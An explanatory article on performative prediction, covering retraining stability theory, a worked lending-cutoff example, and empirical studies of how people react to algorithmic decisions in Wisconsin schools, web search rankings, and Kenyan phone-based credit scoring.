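# When people react to a system's decisions rather than its predictions

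## What does it mean for a model to change the population it is about?

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies predictive models whose use changes the people they make predictions about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" carries out an act instead of describing one. A forecast can likewise change the outcome it describes. When a navigation service tells thousands of drivers that a side road is clear, the road fills up. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and puts it at the top of the page, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from past examples to predict an outcome from recorded features, ignores such effects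 because it assumes that the population stays the same whichever model someone deploys.

Most of the theory treats people as responding to the model or its predictions, but in practice they usually respond to a decision. A loan applicant rarely learns the bank's estimate of their default risk, only whether the bank granted the loan and at what rate. The difference matters because predictions vary smoothly and decisions often do not. A slightly higher score changes the decision only for the few applicants just below the cutoff.

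### From features to new data

A lender that uses a model to decide on loan applications first records features of each applicant, such as income and the number of open credit lines. The model turns these features into a prediction, or score, in this case the probability that the applicant would repay. A decision rule, also called a policy, turns the score into a decision, such as approval at or above a cutoff and refusal below it. The outcome, repayment or default, follows, and the lender adds what it observes to the data for its next model. A performative effect is any change in the population that the deployment causes at any of these steps.

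Lending shows several ways a model can change the population it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, describes a bank that predicts an elevated risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues add the case of customers who learn that a model exists and change their payment patterns to look safer, so that the correlations in the bank's historical data no longer hold. They consider the interest-rate problem easier to fix, since the bank could predict default separately for each rate it might charge. Deploying a model can also change who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes a stylised market in which safer borrowers are more sensitive to price, so higher rates drive them away and leave the lender with a riskier pool,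 even though nobody with a given risk score has become more likely to default.

In each case, a decision, actual or hoped for, connects the model to people's reaction. The standard mathematics represents only the model and the resulting population, so it doesn't specify at which step people react.

### Can a public forecast come true?

The worry that a prediction can change its own outcome is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible, because a forecast published with authority would itself cause economic activity that altered the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). Forecasts of natural events don't have this problem.

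Grunberg and Modigliani gave a formal reply in 1954 in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which studied prices, and Herbert Simon gave one the same year for election polls. If P is the published forecast and R(P) is the outcome after the public hears it, the forecast comes true when R(P) = P. For example, if some voters like to back a winner, a candidate's vote share might be R(P) = 0.3 + 0.5P. A forecast of 50% would then lead to a vote share of 55%, while a forecast of 60% would come true. Finding an accurate forecast is no harder when voters favour the underdog. If R(P) = 0.8 − 0.5P, the forecast that comes true is about 53%.

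In general, some forecast will come true if the outcome is bounded and R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal. The graph of R is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast comes true. For a single number, this follows from the intermediate value theorem. For several numbers at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

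This proves that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster may never find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found, however, that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

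The continuity condition is also needed, because without it there may be no forecast that comes true. For example, if all voters abandon a candidate whose published share is 50% or more and back one whose share is lower, then R jumps from 1 to 0 at 50% and every forecast is wrong. Cutoffs in decision rules can cause such jumps.

### Stable models and optimal models

Unlike Morgenstern's forecaster, a predictive model issues a separate prediction for each person, based on that person's features, and either the features or the outcomes may change in response. Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters θ, a list of numbers such as the weights on income and credit lines. Their central device is the distribution map D, which assigns to each θ a population D(θ), the joint distribution of features and outcomes that results when someone deploys that model. The map doesn't specify why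 the population changes, so it represents strategic applicants, punishing interest rates and departing customers in the same way. D(θ) also doesn't depend on which models were deployed earlier, so deploying the same model again gives the same population. If only the outcomes change, the effect is called outcome performativity.

A loss function scores a model's error on one person. Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average loss of model θ on the population that another model φ has brought about. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the population that it brings about itself:

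PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model is performatively optimal if no available model has lower performative risk. A model θ is performatively stable if no available model has lower loss on the population that θ produces when deployed, that is, if θ minimises Risk(·, D(θ)). Retraining on that population then gives no reason to change the model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes both concepts in terms of game theory. Stable models correspond to Nash equilibria, in which each side does its best against what the other is currently doing. Optimal models correspond to Stackelberg equilibria, in which the decision-maker commits first and anticipates the response.

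An institution can check a model's stability with its own data by deploying the model, collecting new data, refitting, and seeing whether the refitted model does any better. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that optimality is much harder to certify, because the institution would have to know how every other model would perform on the population that model would create.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the stable model, where retraining settles, can differ from the optimal model, which has the lowest average squared error once its own effect on people is counted. There are two kinds of people, x = +1 and x = −1. The model predicts that an event happens to a person with probability 0.5 + θx. The true probability is 0.5 + μx + εθx, so the prediction partly fulfils itself, with strength ε. Retraining settles where θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimum is θ =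 μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable model has θ ≈ 0.267 and predicts 77% for people with x = +1, which is also how often the event then happens to them. The optimal model has θ = 0.4 and predicts 90% for the same group. The event happens to 80% of them, but the model's average squared error across both groups is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.170 against 0.179.

The optimal model has the lowest performative risk here because its exaggerated predictions push outcomes closer to certainty, and near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A model can achieve low performative risk by predicting the current population well or by moving the population somewhere more predictable. The definition of an optimal model doesn't distinguish between the two, so an optimal model doesn't necessarily leave the people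 concerned better off.

### When retraining settles down

Institutions usually meet a shifting population by retraining. They fit a new model to the data produced under the last one, deploy it, and repeat:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

In the two-kinds example, each round replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.25θ. Starting from 0, θ becomes 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and approaches about 0.267. Each round reduces the remaining gap to a quarter of its previous size.

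The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which something similar happens in general. It uses a measure of how strongly the population reacts. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one must shift the data points of one population to turn it into the other. With ε = 0 the population never reacts. The theorem also needs two properties of the loss. It must be γ-strongly convex in θ, which means that it curves upward everywhere at least as much as a parabola with curvature γ. And it must be β-smooth: its gradient, the slope with respect to θ, changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or in the data. If ε < γ/β, then repeated retraining converges from any starting point to a unique stable model, and after t rounds

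‖θₜ − θ_stable‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ_stable‖.

With εβ/γ = 1/2, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth.

The proof compares the effects of deploying two different models, θ and φ. Sensitivity bounds the distance between the resulting populations by ε‖θ − φ‖. Smoothness then bounds the difference between their average gradients at any given point by βε‖θ − φ‖. Under strong convexity with parameter γ, a gradient change of size g moves the minimum by at most g/γ, so the two retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖ apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to the same point from any starting model.

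Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. For example, suppose the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss βyθ is linear in θ, and the outcome is y = εθ. Zero is stable, but from any other start, retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. This happens because the loss has no curvature, so a small change in y can move its minimum from one end of the range to the other.

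If the loss changes by at most L_z per unit of change in the data, then every stable point lies within 2L_zε/γ of every optimum. When reactions are weak and curvature is strong, retraining therefore gets close to the best model without searching for it. When reactions are strong, the bound is loose, and searching for the optimum directly is difficult because the performative risk can be concave, shaped like a hill instead of a valley, even when every condition of the retraining theorem holds. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) addresses this difficulty by trying nearby deployments to estimate how the population will shift.

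Past the limit, stable models become hard to compute as well as hard to reach. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1, even by a small margin. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and a population that shifts linearly with the model.

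Extra structure can make retraining converge. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and a multiple of the deployed prediction. Adding a penalty on large predictions then makes retraining converge to a rescaled version of the first part, however large the multiple. But in the basic model, outcomes again respond in proportion to the prediction itself, rather than to a decision based on it.

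The founding paper's own test also has people react to predictions rather than decisions. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation with 18,357 records from a public credit data set, in which applicants could alter three of ten features, including the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the changes were small and failed to converge when they were large. The simulated applicants lower their predicted default risk by an amount that depends smoothly on the model's weights, whether or not the change wins them a loan. Real applicants who care about the loan would behave differently.

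### A lender with a cutoff

Suppose a lender's applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each score equals the applicant's true probability of repaying. A repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1, so a loan to someone with score s earns 2s − 1 on average, which is positive when s is above 0.50. If nobody reacts, approving everyone above a cutoff c earns c − c² per applicant. The best cutoff is 0.50, which earns 0.25.

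If people can react to the decision, applicants up to 0.1 below the cutoff raise their scores exactly to it, without becoming better risks. With the cutoff at 0.50, someone at 0.30 can't reach it and someone at 0.80 already clears it, so neither changes their score. Everyone whose true score is between 0.40 and 0.50 now shows 0.50. They make up a tenth of all applicants and repay 45% of the time, so each costs the lender 0.10 on average. The lender's earnings fall to 0.24.

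Suppose that the lender retrains by choosing, in steps of 0.01, the cutoff that would have earned the most on the latest data, and that it learns whether each applicant, including those it refuses, would have repaid. The second assumption is generous, since decision-makers commonly lack data on the full population, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) stresses. The lender sees a loss-making cluster at 0.50 and moves the cutoff to 0.51 to exclude it. The cluster re-forms at 0.51, now made up of people with true scores between 0.41 and 0.51. The lender keeps raising the cutoff until it reaches 0.55, where people in the cluster repay half the time and the lender just breaks even on them.

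| Cutoff | Lowest true score approved | Repayment rate of those who moved up | Earnings per applicant | Cutoff after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 45% | 0.2400 | 0.51 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 50% | 0.2475 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 55% | 0.2500 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.2475 | 0.50 |

The optimal cutoff is 0.60. At that cutoff, the applicants who move up are exactly those with true scores between 0.50 and 0.60, all of them worth lending to. The lender earns 0.25 again, though good risks in that range must now inflate their scores to get a loan. A lender using a cutoff of 0.55 cannot see this in its data. On the population that the 0.55 cutoff has produced, a cutoff of 0.60 appears to earn only 0.24, because it would turn away the whole cluster at 0.55 and some honest applicants above it. That estimate is wrong because raising the cutoff to 0.60 would also move the cluster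 to 0.60.

Every cutoff from 0.55 to 0.60 is stable. In that range the cluster at least breaks even and everyone below it is a bad risk, so the lender has no reason to exclude the cluster or to lower the cutoff. A lender that starts above 0.60 finds good risks among the people it refuses, lowers its cutoff to 0.50, and then raises it to 0.55. The final cutoff therefore depends on the starting one, and a lender that starts anywhere outside the stable range ends at 0.55, the least profitable cutoff in that range.

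### Why the theorem does not cover a yes/no rule

The retraining theorem guarantees a single stable point, but this lender has an interval of them because its loss doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The applicants' reaction is not too strong or too abrupt, since raising the cutoff by 0.01 changes the scores they show by only about 0.002 on average, a sensitivity of 0.2. But an applicant who shows 0.57 and would repay earns the lender 1 under every cutoff up to 0.57 and nothing under any higher one. As a function of the cutoff, this payoff is flat on both sides of a jump. It has no curvature, so no γ above zero exists, and the jump rules out any finite β. The jump is also why the example uses steps of 0.01. Without them, the best reply to a cluster at 0.50 would be the smallest cutoff above 0.50, and no such number exists.

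The population can also change abruptly in other settings. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that assign extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A tiny change in the model can move a student across the cutoff and abruptly change the student's real chance of graduating. They conclude that the distribution map is often discontinuous when institutions act on thresholds. The population as a whole can still change gradually if few students have scores near the cutoff, since few then cross it at a time. In the extreme case, everyone crosses together. Perdomo and colleagues construct such a case, where the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more and 1 otherwise. No stable model exists, and retraining alternates endlessly between predicting 0 and predicting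 1.

Farina and Perdomo showed how to keep a form of stability without assuming anything about how the population reacts. The institution runs a no-regret algorithm, an online learning procedure whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. It then picks at random among the models the algorithm produced. This mixture is stable in the sense that no single model would have had lower loss on the data the mixture generates. Their follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), cuts the number of deployments needed to roughly the number of model parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision.

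Both guarantees require a loss that is convex in the model's parameters. A lender making yes-or-no decisions can meet this condition if it fits a repayment score with a standard convex loss and then applies a fixed cutoff, but not if it tunes the cutoff for profit, as the lender above does. Farina and Perdomo show that without convexity, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist.

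## Where do people react to decisions, and how strong is the reaction?

A predicted probability affects people only once somebody acts on it. Institutions use predictions to allocate things such as loans, tutoring, hospital follow-up or the top place on a results page. Loan applicants rarely learn their scores, and people searching the web see an ordered list of results without the relevance scores behind it. Almost nobody sees the model's parameters, although the distribution map formally depends on them. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider that dependence convenient for proofs but unrealistic in most situations, because institutions tend to keep their models private.

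Some people don't see the decision. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received lists with a colour next to each student's name: green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high. In The Markup's *We're not living a predicted life* (2023), a student wrote that many students were surprised to learn of the practice. Students who don't know about the score can't try to change it, but a counsellor who sees red next to a student's name can still affect what happens to that student.

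### Two channels from decisions to data

A decision can affect a person directly, as when a place in a training program makes someone employable or a higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay. This is a treatment effect, the difference between a person's outcome under one decision and under another. People can also notice who gets which decision and adapt, for example by paying off a credit card before applying for a mortgage. If they do this to get a better decision, it is a strategic response.

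A system's decisions can change both the outcomes it predicts and the data it uses. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a hospital that predicts which patients will soon return after discharge and arranges follow-up care for those at high risk. If the care works, fewer of them return, although their records at discharge look the same as before. A patient who knows about the extra care might also exaggerate symptoms at the discharge interview, which changes the record but not the true risk.

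The two channels cause different errors in a retrained model. After successful follow-up care, high-risk patients do well in the hospital's new data, so a model that doesn't account for the care will underestimate the risk of similar patients who go without it. When patients exaggerate their symptoms, the new data include severe reported symptoms from people who were never very ill, so the model will give those symptoms less weight, even for patients who report them honestly.

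Treatment decisions can also make a prediction come true. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a model predicts a high chance of death, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The model then appears accurate, and training on such cases reinforces the error.

*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) makes the same distinction between strategic behaviour and treatments. For a routing app, it measures the strength of the reaction as the share of sampled drivers who changed their route because of the predictions. Such a count is possible when the change is visible. But nobody can identify which Wisconsin students graduated only because of a red label, so measuring a treatment effect requires comparing similar people who received different decisions.

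### Does a high-risk label help students graduate?

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found such a comparison in how the state assigned its labels. The system put an error margin around each score, about 0.03 on either side for most students, and compared that range with a cutoff of 0.785. Students whose whole range was below the cutoff received the high-risk label, those whose whole range was above it received the low-risk label, and everyone else received the moderate label. For most students, high risk therefore meant a score below about 0.755 and low risk a score above about 0.815. Each year about 11% of students received the high-risk label and 6% the moderate one.

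Among about 215,000 eighth-graders in four cohorts, 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The scores ranked students well, but these figures don't measure the labels' effect, because the groups would have differed even without labels.

The study therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Students with scores of 0.754 and 0.756 have almost the same predicted chances of graduating, but only the first gets the high-risk label, which brings priority for help. Perdomo and colleagues took students within 0.01 of each boundary, fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the two lines at the boundary. They included only districts whose staff had logged on to the system at least once a year, about two-thirds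 of the total.

Moving a student from the moderate-risk to the high-risk category raised the chance of on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Moving a student from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.1). Both estimates are positive, as the state hoped, but both intervals include zero. The first interval excludes zero only at the much weaker 75% level, where it runs from 0.8 to 8.7 points.

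The uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of students near the cutoffs. The comparison at the high-risk boundary included only 1,888 students. With the same 4.8-point estimate, the study would have needed roughly twice as many for the 95% interval to lie entirely above zero. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) had the same difficulty in *Actions Have Consequences*. Their method deliberately varies predictions between groups and tests whether the groups' outcomes differ. It often works, but some settings allow too few interventions to detect a real effect, so a null result there is only weak evidence that people don't react.

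Even a real effect would be hard to interpret, because schools could respond to the label in different ways. The department recommended that they look at high-risk students first. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that it gave them no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. The 4.8 points are therefore an average over tutoring, counselling and, in some schools, perhaps nothing. The average could also include harm to some students. A contributor to The Markup's article feared that the words "high risk" would discourage those who were already struggling.

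The estimate also applies only to students near the boundary. Even if the high-risk label raised every labelled student's chance of graduating by 4.8 points, Wisconsin's overall graduation rate would rise by about half a point, from around 90%. Earlier randomised trials give little reason to expect a larger effect. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal trial in 73 schools, with about 38,000 students, that assigned about half of the schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but researchers saw no effect on the other outcomes they measured, such as suspensions and low grades.

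Wisconsin's students graduated more often than their scores implied, but successful help cannot explain all of the difference. White students with scores near 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time, a gap of 45 percentage points, while the effect of help would be only a few points. The scores must have been too low for other reasons. Non-white students who graduated at the same rate had scores near 0.6, so a school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have reached the white students before them.

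### What happens to a search result that moves down

Reactions can be measured much more precisely in web search, because people react within seconds and search many times a day. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing results before the user saw them. For each Google query, the extension chose at random between the original page and six altered versions. Three versions each swapped two of the top three ordinary results. One hid the shopping box, another hid the box and the top advertisements, and the last hid both and swapped the first two results.

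The rearrangement took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice, and anyone who repeated a query got the same version. Eighty-five volunteers kept the extension running during their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers discarded clicks on pages that the extension could not read reliably, and each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently while they were still aware of the study. That left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

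Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it traded places with the second result, a loss of 44%. Moving it down two places reduced its share of clicks by 27 percentage points, well over half of its usual share. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it traded places with the third. The extension assigned the order at random, so these losses came from users reacting to the order itself, not from differences in relevance.

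Whichever result appeared first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that this makes all of the rankings they tried close to performatively stable. If a search engine treated clicks as evidence of relevance, its own data would confirm almost any of these orders. Google's order was not arbitrary, however, since its usual top result drew more clicks from first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved them there.

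The experiment's largest figure, a 66% loss of clicks for the first result, combines demotion with other changes to the page. Compared with a page that had no shopping box or top advertisements, the first result lost 23% of its clicks when the box was added, 44% when both were added, and 66% when it was also moved to second place. These figures come from queries for which Google normally shows a shopping box, which produced only 3.2% of the clicks, or roughly 1,500 across all the versions. Demotion alone also led to a 44% loss, but that figure comes from Google queries of every kind and is much better supported.

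The volunteers were a convenience sample, recruited personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other users, but the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom for a two-place demotion. The experiment also measures only the immediate reaction. Its analysis assumes that an altered page doesn't change how someone handles later searches. This is plausible for small, unnoticed changes but less so for a lasting decline in quality. The Commission's file describes an earlier experiment on Bing that had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

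Website owners couldn't react because they didn't know the extension had moved their sites in the ranking. Ordinarily they do react, and firms spend many millions of dollars a year adjusting their sites to rank higher. The experiment therefore isolates the direct effect of a ranking decision on a site's traffic, without the owners' strategic response.

### Performative power

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed their experiment to estimate performative power, a measure that Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced in *Performative Power* (2022). It is the largest average change that a firm's available actions can cause among the people or businesses it deals with. Let a₀ be the firm's current action, A the set of alternatives, and z(u, a) the outcome for participant u under action a. Then

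PP = the maximum over a in A of the average over u of E|z(u, a₀) − z(u, a)|,

where E is the expected value over any randomness in the outcome. In the search experiment, each u is a query, and z is 1 if the user clicks on the result in question and 0 otherwise.

This kind of experiment gives a lower bound on performative power. The firm may have stronger actions than the ones the researchers tried, and changes in opposite directions cancel out in a click rate, while the formula counts both. If a demotion led users to stop clicking on a result in 25 of 100 queries and to start in 6 others, the click rate would fall by 19 points, although behaviour changed in 31 queries. For the volunteers' searches, the two-place demotion shows that Google's performative power over clicks on its top result was at least 0.27, apart from sampling error.

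Performative power suits decisions better than the sensitivity in the retraining theorem does. Sensitivity bounds how much the population changes per unit of change in the model's parameters, but a swap of two search results has no natural size in those units. Performative power compares whole actions, so it applies to a swapped pair of results, a new cutoff or a withdrawn service, but the answer depends on which actions and outcomes the investigator includes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe using it both to assess what a platform could do and to measure the effect of something it has done.

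The number also has to be compared with a baseline. In a search advertising example from *Performative Power*, an advertisement in the first slot received 0.0048 more clicks per display than one in the second. The second slot's click rate was only about 0.023, so moving up one slot brought an advertiser 21% more clicks, even though 0.0048 looks negligible as a measure of power over viewers.

Power over a results page is still not power over a business, which may have other sources of visitors. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate the missing step with a comparison-shopping site. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting such sites in its search results while giving its own shopping service a prominent box, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. The illustration estimates how much of a site's traffic Google could redirect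 by similar means:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30, or 30%.

| Factor | What it stands for | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Share of referrals to the site that come from Google Search | Assumed, though the Commission reported up to 82% of traffic for such sites |
| 0.7 | Share of those referrals that occur while the site is among the top two results | Assumed |
| 0.8 | Allowance for a 20% smaller effect in second place, applied to both places | Assumed |
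| 0.66 | Loss of clicks in first place from demotion, advertisements and boxes together | Measured, on queries with a shopping box |

The experiment supplies only the last factor. The 20% allowance looks cautious, since demotion by one place alone reduced clicks by 39% for the second result, compared with 44% for the first. The choice of 0.66 matters more, because replacing it with the 44% loss from demotion alone lowers the product to about 20%. Either figure would be a serious loss for a business that depends on visitors, but both are estimates for a hypothetical site, not measurements of a real one.

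### When people know that an algorithm decides

Searchers react to a ranking without knowing that anyone has changed it, but people can respond strategically only if they know or guess what earns a better decision. Many people act on such knowledge when eligibility for public benefits depends on it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% on a follow-up survey, to look poorer. They also cite a case in Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility rule for a social programme and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

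Björkegren and colleagues then tested reactions to a machine-learned rule in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where lenders use apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. Financial regulation kept the researchers from making loans, so their app recorded phone use and paid cash instead. In some weeks it offered a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text message sent. In others it offered up to 1,000 shillings if the model classified the user as, for example, having a high income.

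People changed their outgoing calls and messages more readily than incoming ones, and they changed texts, which are cheap, more than calls. People who could earn money from missed incoming calls also sent more texts, presumably to ask friends to ring them. When the researchers disclosed the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. These models were already weak, since phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income.

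Individual reactions vary widely around the average. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) notes that participants who saw the rule's coefficients tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Those who did not see the coefficients often did not move in the right direction at all. People trying to get a better decision may therefore add noise to the data rather than shift it predictably.

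In more recent experiments, people learned even less about the rule, only whether a human or an AI would judge them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, posted two versions of a real event-planning job on the freelance platform Upwork. Among 278 applicants, those who expected an AI to assess them rated themselves as more analytical than those who expected a human (4.41 against 4.02 on a seven-point scale). The researchers could not guarantee random assignment on the platform, but they found the same pattern in controlled experiments. In one of these, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those facing an AI reported a more analytical approach (6.00 against 5.59) and believed much more strongly that their assessor would value analytical traits.

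That belief may be wrong, in which case applicants distort their self-descriptions without improving their chances. In most of the controlled studies, people only said what they would do in an imagined application. Among 1,421 real applicants who had completed a company's game-based assessment, those who suspected that an algorithm was more involved reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

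Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) observed people's work directly in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Participants were randomly told that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade their captions. Captions competed only with others under the same type of grader, so believing that one type was more lenient gave people no reason to work differently.

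People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones, at 251 characters on average against 229, and spent less time on them, at 85 seconds against 94. Their rate of outside tool use, which the researchers inferred mainly from pasted text, was about 20%, against about 10%. Their captions were also 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower in quality than others of the same length, whether humans or an AI graded them. The quality result is weaker evidence than the others, because the choice of grader also changed caption length, so comparing captions of equal length partly undoes the randomisation.

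In both studies, people reacted to the announcement of who would decide, before they had received any decision. Neither study tracked what people learned from repeated refusals and approvals. Such announcements are becoming more common because the EU's AI Act and laws in Illinois and New York City require organisations to disclose some uses of AI in assessment.

### Why most experiments simulate the reaction

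All of these measurements compare a handful of actions, whereas a distribution map covers every model an institution might deploy. In their 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had recorded such a map from real deployments. A recorded map would cover only the models that somebody had tried, which probably would not include the stable or optimal ones. It would also apply to only one type of model, because the same parameters mean something else in another. Collecting it could be very expensive or unethical, because the institution would have to make decisions about people using models it expects to be bad.

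Reactions can also take years to measure. Drivers respond to a new route recommendation within hours, but borrowers may take years to learn what a lender rewards, and the lender must then wait to see who defaults. Wisconsin trained its eighth-grade model for 2020–21 on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because later students had not yet reached graduation. Any effect of a label therefore took about five years to enter the training data. A decade of annual retraining yields only about ten populations, which also differ for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the pandemic. The search experiment comes closer to showing how behavior changes with the model, because it measured click rates under seven arrangements, but these were fixed edits to a page rather than different trained models.

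Researchers therefore usually specify the reaction themselves. Some experiments are fully synthetic, such as a pricing example in which a fixed formula makes average demand fall in proportion to the price. Others, like the founding paper's credit simulation, start from real records and add an assumed response. The most common assumption is that applicants change their features whenever the gain exceeds the cost. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an alternative in which the decision triggers the reaction: only refused applicants respond, by replacing some of their feature values with those of randomly chosen other people. But all of these simulations test an algorithm against a reaction that its designers chose, and the responses in Kenya were far less orderly than the usual formula implies.

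## How is a reaction to decisions written down?

Anyone who wants to simulate a reaction or estimate one from data must first specify what people react to. The distribution map is usually written D(θ), which makes the population depend on a model's parameters. The population could instead depend on the predictions, the decision rule, each person's own decision, the share of people accepted, or what the population was like before. Each choice implies that an institution can change certain things without changing how people behave.

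### What people react to

In the table, f is the prediction function, which gives a score for every possible set of features x, and π is the decision rule, which gives a decision for every x. The symbol a is one person's decision, y is their outcome, r is the share of people accepted, and d is the previous population.

| What people react to | Notation | Two systems have the same effect if they share | Example |
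|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | D(θ) | Every parameter | Applicants who study a published formula |
| Predictions | D(f) | The score for every possible person | Borrowers who watch their credit score |
| Decision rule | D(π) | The decision for every possible person | Applicants who know what earns a loan |
| Own decision | P(y \| x, a) | The decision for the person in question | A patient who receives follow-up care |
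| Share accepted | D(r) | The acceptance rate | Students deterred by a low admission rate |
| Rule and previous population | Tr(d; π) | The rule and the starting population | Borrowers who take years to adapt |

With D(θ), any change to the parameters may change the population. For example, swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with their connections, changes θ without changing any prediction, but D(θ) still allows people to react. Kehrenberg and colleagues use this form through most of their survey because it is the most general. A theorem about D(θ) must therefore also cover reactions that nobody would expect.

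Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, let the population depend on the prediction function instead. This rules out reactions to anything inside the model, such as anger at a lender that uses postcodes, if another model gives everyone the same scores without them. In return, it yields a retraining theorem for neural networks. The original theorem needs a loss that curves upward in the parameters, which neural networks rarely provide, but squared error always curves upward in the prediction itself. Mofakhami and colleagues require curvature γ only there, and they bound the reaction by

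χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖².

The left-hand side, the χ² divergence, measures how much more or less common each kind of person becomes. The right-hand side contains the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. Retraining converges when √(Cε)·M/γ is below 1, where M is the largest slope of the loss and C limits how much deployment can reweight the population. For neural networks, retraining converges only to a small neighbourhood of a stable model.

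The χ² divergence is finite only if neither population contains a kind of person that the other lacks. The earlier lender's applicants violate this condition, because raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.51 moves their cluster to a score that almost nobody showed before.

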